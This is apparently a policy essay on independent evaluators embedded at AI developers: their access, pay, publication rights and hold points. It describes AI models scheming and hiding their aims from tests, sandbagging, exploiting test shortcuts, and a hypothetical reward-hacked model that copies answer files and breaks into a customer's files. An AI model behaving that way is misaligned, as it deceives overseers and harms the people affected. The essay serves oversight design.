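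*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will still pay Accenture and that it acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better. The old audits in Gujarat had the same weakness, although the trial there can't show that Accenture will be lenient.

Anthropic said the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". This statement makes it harder for the company to blame an evaluator after an accident.

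On 15 October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR and a three-tier system for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. CNA reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. Requiring approval is understandable when a careless sentence could help somebody make a weapon, but it also lets Anthropic block harmless criticism.

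Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier also get access similar to an employee's, and Infobae reported that METR was the only evaluator in that tier.

Six METR staff have office space, company computers and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data or legally privileged material. Anthropic also withholds details of how the models are built, because it fears they could leak through evaluators who may also work for its rivals. It says it will generally try to share these details, after an internal review, when they are very important. This could be the case if, for example, a new design made a model's reasoning harder for humans to follow.

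Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators are doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the six can't easily ask a colleague whether something odd they have noticed is important, which is the kind of advice the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse needed.

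Anthropic admitted that its comparison with bank supervision was imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

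Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing well. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a separate METR assessment of its monitoring.

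Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might make another offer. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, even if the company isn't acting as an inspector.

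The table compares these agreements with the one between Anthropic and METR. A dash means the announcements and press accounts used for the table do not give that term.

| Agreement | Access | Talks with employees | Choice of evaluator's staff | Pay | Redaction right | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly equal to the company's risk assessors, with exceptions | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | — | None | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | METR may criticise redactions publicly |
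| OpenAI and Apollo | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, within agreed claims and periods | Authorised employees; OpenAI joins in before substantive talks with others | — | — | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Apollo may explain publicly how redactions affect its conclusions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A few models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Employees OpenAI has approved | OpenAI must approve them | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
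| OpenAI and METR | Versions of the model and records from one training run | — | — | None | — | — |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Models' internal workings | — | — | — | — | — |

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it would look bad. That promise is useful, but Apollo may find it hard to tell whether a security reason is genuine without seeing the information.

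Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete terms. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

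### Who controls what evaluators publish

In the weeks before Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. A Reuters report carried by CNA quoted a person familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had recently become more open. METR publicly proposed its own terms on 14 October, the day before the agreement. It wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

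The companies had some reason to worry, because an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could later work for another or have the information stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's computer systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case.

Controls on publication can hide safety problems as well as trade secrets. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

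Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But the requirement gives OpenAI some control over facts that leave no written trace, such as a manager's warning not to raise a concern. At Kennedy Space Center, investigators got much of their information about pressure on inspectors from interviews rather than inspection records.

Transluce is under a more definite restriction and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one of them. Inside access is most useful for these models, since outsiders can test released ones without working in OpenAI's offices. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers should see them. The public will have to rely on the committee to act, much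 as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors relied on regulators to act on the regulators' own secret warnings to the bank.

On paper, Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR more freedom than it had at OpenAI. In its November review of Anthropic, METR was allowed to say that redactions had limited what it could report. It could not say this independently after the summer exercise at OpenAI. Readers who know that something is missing can treat the remaining evidence more cautiously.

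### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Several AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's agreements fell far short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. Evaluators with that access could see whether engineers had raised a concern that never reached a formal document.

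Von Arx also thought conversations with employees were important because they "help you find your blind spots". Under Apollo's terms, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved. An engineer with a complaint about a manager might reasonably decide to keep quiet. At nuclear power stations, by contrast, employees can take safety concerns straight to the resident inspector.

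Mother Jones argued that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what evaluators could examine, or give each organisation different terms. It pointed out that OpenAI had described METR's assessment as narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI had said they fulfilled the White House accord but had not mentioned the September promise.

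OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

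The critics have the better argument about the promise itself. Transluce stated that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it had no obvious reason to understate that access. The lack of industry standards may explain why OpenAI is starting cautiously, but the company did not need them to know what access its own employees have.

Giving each organisation different terms is easier to defend. Apollo needs different records to study subversion than Transluce needs to judge a set of tests, and evaluators with separate tasks have less opportunity to leave work to one another. But there may be nobody in a position to notice a problem that falls between the tasks. An evaluator with freedom closer to an employee's could investigate such a problem beyond their assigned task.

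The agreements may also improve. Transluce's staff will start at OpenAI in early December, and the two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. Transluce's published list of the requests OpenAI granted and refused should help outsiders judge whether the company is moving towards what Altman promised.

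## Design choices for evaluators inside AI developers

No binding standard yet governs how AI developers treat the evaluators they let in, so each developer and evaluator negotiate their own terms. Both sides have published the terms they would like. According to Infobae, Anthropic thinks evaluators need enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to behave well. It also thinks they should be financially and operationally independent, see how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work, and be free to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in its AEF-1 standard.

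Few people object to these principles in general, but developers and evaluators disagree about who decides what an evaluator looks at, whom they may talk to, and what happens when they find something.

### What evaluators examine

Evaluators can check the safety claims a developer makes, repeat its tests, or look wherever they expect to find trouble.

OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety claims, which it defines as specific assertions about a model that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). For example, a developer might claim that a model can't send data out of its test environment without setting off an alarm. A safety case combines such claims into one argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately, and states what risk remains. OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence supports the case, whether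 staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. It expects several assessors to divide this work by expertise.

An evaluator can check a specific claim, as METR did when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But the developer chooses the claims. It helps that a safety case has to state its assumptions, but the people writing it can list only those they know they are making. Before Davis-Besse, for example, the nuclear industry and its regulator both assumed that plant staff would notice a leak before it did serious damage.

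Repeating the developer's tests is a good way to catch careless or dishonest results, but it also repeats any flaw in their design. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours. A second team that ran the same tests without reading the transcripts would probably have confirmed the wrong figure.

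Tests can also make a model look too weak. Models performed up to 59 per cent better in a hacking test when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let them process 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) instead of 10 million. Performance was still rising at the higher limit. If a developer and its evaluator both stop at 10 million, they will agree on a figure that is too low.

A model may also recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developer to remove a skill or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of this kind. The result was reassuring, but Apollo could not be sure the model would behave the same way when it did not suspect a test.

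The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes between assessors who apply their own methods and those who give the developer extra capacity. Assessors with their own methods are more likely to find what the developer missed. Extra capacity helps when a company has too few specialists, but assessors who use the developer's methods may miss the same problems.

METR has argued for more freedom to explore. Its October proposal tried to set out a comprehensive way to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI agreed to something narrower, but under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

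Evaluators who choose what to investigate can easily run out of time, or may spend months following interesting leads without reaching a conclusion anyone can act on. A developer could give them a list of claims to check and reserve perhaps a quarter of their hours for questions they choose themselves. The shuttle inspectors at Kennedy Space Center had little such protected time, and when they wanted a final look at the main engines, they had to take it informally.

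Readers also need to know how thorough a review was. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, has proposed four assurance levels, ranging from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. Without such a scale, a developer could describe both a two-day visit and a year of forensic work as an independent audit. Most reviews so far would probably rank low on this scale, because evaluators have relied heavily on records the developer supplied, as the Navy's reviewers did with Bradken's steel certificates for three decades.

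### Access and private conversations

Outside evaluators may see only a finished model, or also unfinished versions and the records of how the company made them. Apollo Research argues for "training-run assessments", in which an evaluator examines versions of the model saved during training, the tasks the company set it, the rewards it received and what it did to earn them. The evaluator also examines how the developer responded to warning signs.

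Apollo's main reason for assessing models during training is that testing the finished model is a poor way to detect scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them. A deceptive model that knew about a test could behave safely until its release (Apollo Research, 2026). Evaluators would then need to study its internal workings as well as its answers. This reasoning is persuasive, although nobody has yet shown how many faults assessments during training catch that other tests miss.

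Investigating an accident requires different access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records and interview staff. They could then look for the training that encouraged the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

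OpenAI prefers to vary access with the task. It wants assessors who test safeguards to have what it calls grey box access, which usually means that testers know something about how a system works but can't see all of it. Assessors with that access may be able to find out whether an attacker could get past a safeguard, but they couldn't find out whether managers had ignored an engineer's warning about it.

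Wider access increases the risk of a leak, and some evaluators limit it themselves. Apollo Research tries to share sensitive information with as few people as practical. At Anthropic, a similar restriction stops METR's six evaluators from consulting their colleagues at METR. One remedy would be to clear a few outside specialists in advance, so that an evaluator who sees something odd in a training record has someone to ask.

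METR also wants private interviews with staff. UA.News reported that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI also requires Apollo to confirm what employees say before publishing it. That rule already guards against rumours, so OpenAI does not need to control which employees Apollo speaks to as well.

Experience elsewhere supports letting employees talk to evaluators privately. Someone who fears retaliation, as many members of Boeing's unit did, is unlikely to ask a manager for permission to see an evaluator. A developer could let any employee contact evaluators in confidence and promise not to ask who had done so. Evaluators would then have to protect the employee's identity while looking for other evidence, which is difficult if only a few people knew what the employee reported.

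### Who selects and pays

Developers currently choose their own evaluators. Developers can pay these evaluators, as Anthropic pays Accenture, or rely on nonprofits that raise money elsewhere. A common fund or a government could also pay the evaluators, and either could choose them too.

METR relies on donations and raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. It refuses donations from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer.

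These rules reduce the reward for a lenient report but leave the developer free to choose a different evaluator next time. The Gujarat trial changed selection, pay and checking together, and the researchers thought each reform depended on the others. Paying evaluators from a common fund would therefore do less to encourage honest reports if developers still chose the evaluators.

Random assignment would be hard to copy at present. Gujarat had enough auditors to spread across hundreds of plants, but only a handful of organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and they specialise. A random draw might assign a biosecurity group to look for scheming, which would not be very useful. An independent body could instead choose from the evaluators with the right skills and let the developer object only on security grounds or because of a conflict of interest. The body would have to publish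 how many objections each developer made, because otherwise a developer could keep objecting until it got the evaluator it wanted.

Someone also needs to check the evaluators. Universities might be able to rerun a small random share of the evaluators' tests and reread some of the transcripts, as engineering colleges back-checked the auditors in Gujarat. The university team should record its own conclusions before seeing the evaluators', because pairs in Cymek's experiment performed well when findings were hidden.

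### How long evaluators stay

Developers have sometimes given outside testers more than 20 working days with a model before its release, sometimes less than a week, and sometimes no time at all. A longer period lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and rerun the ones that break, but it costs more and keeps the developer's staff busy for longer. The pilots at OpenAI, at six weeks and four months, are long by comparison.

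Four months is still short compared with the stays of bank examiners and reactor inspectors, which can last years. An evaluator who arrives after a training run has started will miss the decisions that shaped it, and one who leaves before the developer has repaired a fault can't confirm the repair. It would make sense for the stay to last from the planning of a large run until the developer has dealt with the findings.

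Longer stays also give evaluators more time to adopt the developer's outlook. The evidence doesn't identify a safe limit. The NRC has moved its limit from five years to ten, mainly because it was short of staff, and one New York Fed supervisor claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks.

Developers would worry that evaluators who moved from one developer to another would take secrets with them. Evaluators could return to their own organisation instead. In a team of six, for example, three could leave each year, so that nobody stayed longer than two years and newcomers always had experienced colleagues. A one-year ban on joining the developer afterwards, like the one for senior bank examiners, would reduce the temptation to go easy on the developer in the hope of a job there. But it might discourage applicants, and evaluators are already hard to recruit.

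The number of evaluators may matter as much as how long they stay. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of Anthropic's agreement with METR, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that bank examiners work in teams and have decades of established practice to draw on. He expected the METR staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wanted Anthropic to admit more evaluators as its models became more capable. He is right that six people will miss a lot, but the NRC has only two or three resident inspectors at a site, supported by visiting specialists, and they manage by choosing what to inspect.

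### Publication and redactions

Evaluators may need the developer's approval to publish a report, or the developer may only be able to remove certain kinds of information. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software usually give the maker time to repair them, but they often set a deadline of about 90 days, after which they publish anyway. Without a deadline, a developer could delay an embarrassing report until it finished the repair.

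METR's November review of Anthropic shows that redactions can matter a lot even when the evaluator is free to publish. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its progress. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. Outsiders therefore know roughly how fast METR thinks Anthropic is moving but can't judge whether the pace will last.

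The rest of the report was still useful. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of the reviewers at METR, compared it with Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She could not have made that comparison if Anthropic had been able to block the whole report.

A neutral reader with access to the full text, such as a government body or a retired judge with a technical adviser, could check the redactions. This reader would say whether the redacted material fell within the agreed categories and whether leaving it out changed the report's meaning, without publishing the material itself.

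Reports should also describe their methods in enough detail for others to judge them. OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators state which claim they tested, which version of the system and safeguards they used, how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked for cheating or deliberate underperformance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), proposes principles for developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers alike. Common rules would make it easier to compare a developer's test with an outsider's. Similarly, the rotation of bank examiners exposed differences between two agencies because both used the same rating scale.

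### What evaluators can do with a finding

An evaluator's terms might allow them to report a worrying result only to the staff responsible. Broader terms could also let them tell the board or a government, or delay the work.

For most faults, it is enough for evaluators to report to the developer's staff, since engineers usually want to fix them. This fails when the people who receive the report are also under pressure to deliver. Government employees already knew about the illegal waste at Rocky Flats and the broken cameras at Y-12, and examiners had warned Silicon Valley Bank 31 times, so more skilled inspectors were not needed to find these problems.

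Letting evaluators take their findings to the developer's board helps if board members have the time and knowledge to disagree with the chief executive. Requiring the developer to reply to findings would also help. The US energy secretary has a similar duty to answer the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and it has sometimes helped. A developer could promise to answer each serious finding within 30 days and publish the answer with the evaluator's report.

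An evaluator who can inform a government has more influence if someone there has the power to act, but employees may become more guarded. This matters more for early doubts that an engineer hasn't yet checked than for immediate dangers, which nobody would expect an evaluator to keep quiet about. The evaluators' terms could therefore require them to report immediate dangers and let them use their judgement about other concerns.

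The strongest option is a hold point, where a developer could agree not to start a large training run, use the new model internally or release it until an evaluator had signed off. But delay is expensive when thousands of computer chips sit idle, so managers would press evaluators to sign quickly. Thiokol's staff gave NASA's inspectors 15 minutes' notice and then carried on without them.

A few hold points, placed where a mistake would be hard to undo, would be easier to defend against that pressure. The hold must also not depend on a record that staff can forget to create. A Boeing aircraft left the factory without its bolts because such a record was never created. For a training run, the developer could configure its computers so that the run cannot start without the evaluator's digital key.

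No evaluator is known to have such a veto today. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that in the usual process, testing leads to fixes and more testing, and the developer decides whether to release the model. A developer unwilling to grant a veto could let a named executive override the evaluator, but only by signing a statement of reasons that the board would see.

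### Whether a small nonprofit can check a developer

The blogger SE Gyges argued in September 2026 that a small nonprofit can't act as a check on a developer that can revoke its access, especially when the two have close social ties. Others have made a similar criticism of the investigation at OpenAI that followed the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that the investigators needed the company's goodwill to take part in future investigations.

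METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. El Destape reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that some of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement whose members helped create the field of AI safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

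Social ties could make an evaluator too trusting even if nobody intends to favour the developer. People who trained together may also share blind spots about which dangers are realistic. But METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including that the company's public report understated how fast its work was accelerating. Those conclusions are some evidence of independence, although outsiders can't see any criticism that METR chose not to make.

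The usual argument for letting evaluators hire former employees of AI developers is that nobody else has the necessary expertise. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes has said that METR struggled to hire enough researchers even after raising a lot of money. A rule against hiring former employees of developers would make this shortage worse. Evaluation is also an immature science, and developers and evaluators both told NPR that it can't yet ensure AI systems will behave as people intend.

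This reply is partly right. AISI shows that a government can employ capable testers, so the expertise, though scarce, is not confined to a few nonprofits. But a new inspectorate would probably recruit from the same small group of people, who would bring many of the same friendships with them. Government employment would mainly change who could dismiss them.

Defenders of the current arrangements also point out that evaluators can publish the conditions under which they worked. METR has said that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits on its work, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Such disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a favourable conclusion, but it doesn't supply the evidence the evaluator never saw or stop a developer from choosing an evaluator that discloses less next year.

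Gyges's objection is therefore a better argument for changing the terms than for excluding nonprofits. A developer could guarantee access for a fixed period and agree to end it early only for a stated reason, such as a leak, that the evaluator may dispute in public. The evaluator could also invite people outside its usual circle to review its work, though neither step would give a nonprofit the powers of a bank examiner.

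### Private evaluators and public powers

Governments have started to decide how far they will rely on private evaluators. In the White House Accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reported that these steps were voluntary and that the accord signalled no government regulation for now. The companies arrange their own evaluations, and the accord gives no outsider the power to stop a model.

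Two California bills from 2025 would have given the state a role in supervising AI certifiers and auditors, but neither became law that year. Under the early version of SB 813, the state would have approved the private bodies whose certificates gave developers some protection in court. Developers might then have looked for an undemanding certifier. AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditor misconduct. Registration would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it would not give auditors any access to the developers they evaluate.

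The European Union has gone much further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a serious risk that could affect the EU as a whole. It can require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

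| Measure | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | The company | Voluntary pledge, September 2026 |
| California SB 813, early version | Private bodies the state approves | The company; the private body could refuse a certificate | Did not become law in 2025 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who register with the state | The company | Did not become law in 2025 |
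| EU AI Act | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The Commission, by order | Enforcement powers in force since August 2026 |

The EU's powers complement those of an embedded evaluator. The Commission can compel a developer to hand over information, but it has no resident inspectors and normally needs to know what to ask for. Evaluators working among the engineers are more likely to notice the early signs of a problem, but they can't make the company act. The European rules also concern models that a company offers in the EU, so they may not apply to a model that an American developer uses only internally, which embedded evaluators could examine.

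A government could combine the two by requiring developers to admit evaluators from an approved list, paying those evaluators from an industry levy, and giving a public agency the power to act on their findings. Sam Altman has proposed a federal framework built on safety cases, according to Constantin. Embedded evaluators could check whether those cases were sound. The agency would still need its own experts to judge the evaluators' reports, a difficulty the FAA has had with Boeing.

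### A training run in six steps

Suppose a developer is about to train a large model by setting it thousands of practice tasks and rewarding it for success. Six evaluators will work inside the company for 50 days each, a total of 300 working days. They could share every check with the company's safety team, or the two groups could divide the checks.

In the shared version, the safety team and the evaluators read the same file at each step and sign the same form. If they disagree, a review meeting of managers and evaluators decides.

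| Step | Who acts | Who checks | Who can stop it | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the run and write its safety case | Research lead | Safety team and evaluators | Review meeting | Company and evaluators |
| Build the practice tasks and rewards | Training team | Safety team and evaluators | Review meeting | Company and evaluators |
| Set up isolation and monitoring | Security team | Safety team and evaluators | Review meeting | Company and evaluators |
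| Run the training | Training team | Safety team and evaluators | Training lead, after consulting both | Company and evaluators |
| Test the finished model | Testing team | Safety team and evaluators, using the same tests | Review meeting | Company and evaluators |
| Release it | Chief executive | Safety team and evaluators | Chief executive, on their joint advice | Company and evaluators |

Now suppose that in 20 of the 2,000 practice tasks, the answer is in a file that the model can open, and the scoring program gives full marks to a model that copies it. Training on these tasks teaches the model to cheat. The training team correctly reports in its summary that every task passed an automatic check, but the check looks only for tasks that crash. The safety team and the evaluators both read the summary and sign.

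The evaluators could have examined the tasks themselves, but they have only 50 working days for each of the six steps. An evaluator who can examine three tasks a day can cover 150 in that time, with about a 79 per cent chance that they include at least one flawed task. Evaluators may also be tempted to examine fewer, since the safety team is supposed to be examining the tasks too.

Months later, the model breaks into a customer's files to find an answer. The company says the evaluators approved the tasks. The evaluators say they relied on the company's summary, and both cite the review meeting. The customer will probably sue the company, but no one there was clearly responsible for finding the flaw.

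In the divided version, each step has its own checker and a named person who can stop it. The evaluators concentrate on three steps.

| Step | Who acts | Who checks | Who can stop it | Who answers inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the run and write its safety case | Research lead | Safety team | Head of safety | Research lead |
| Build the practice tasks and rewards | Training team | Evaluators, from their own random sample | Head of safety, until the team has dealt with the findings | Head of training |
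| Set up isolation and monitoring | Security team | An outside security firm, by trying to break out | The firm, by refusing to release the hold | Head of security |
| Run the training | Training team | Evaluators, from saved versions and records of warnings | Duty officer, immediately | Head of training |
| Test the finished model | Testing team | Evaluators, with their own tests | Head of safety | Head of testing |
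| Release it | Chief executive | Board committee, which confirms that serious findings are closed | Board committee, or a government with the legal power | Chief executive |

The company remains liable to outsiders at every step. The evaluators and the security firm are accountable for doing their own checks properly, not for the company's decisions. The head of safety reports to the board committee, so the people responsible for the schedule can't overrule a decision to stop.

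The evaluators now have 100 working days for each of their three steps. They can examine 300 practice tasks, which raises the chance of including a flawed one to about 96 per cent. One flawed task would be enough to prompt a search for the rest. The training team can then fix them before the run begins, which is much cheaper than retraining the model.

If the evaluators still miss the flaw, it is clear who should have found it and at which step. They also have two more chances to catch it. During the run, a model that has learned to open answer files will leave traces in its records, and afterwards the evaluators test the finished model on tasks the developer has never seen. These later checks use different evidence, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

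Dividing the work leaves the plan without an outside check and the isolation tested by only one firm. A mistake in the isolation could harm outsiders before anyone has time to respond, as happened when Irregular left an internet connection open. It would be worth paying a second firm to attack the same set-up without seeing the first firm's results, and requiring both firms to release the hold before training starts.
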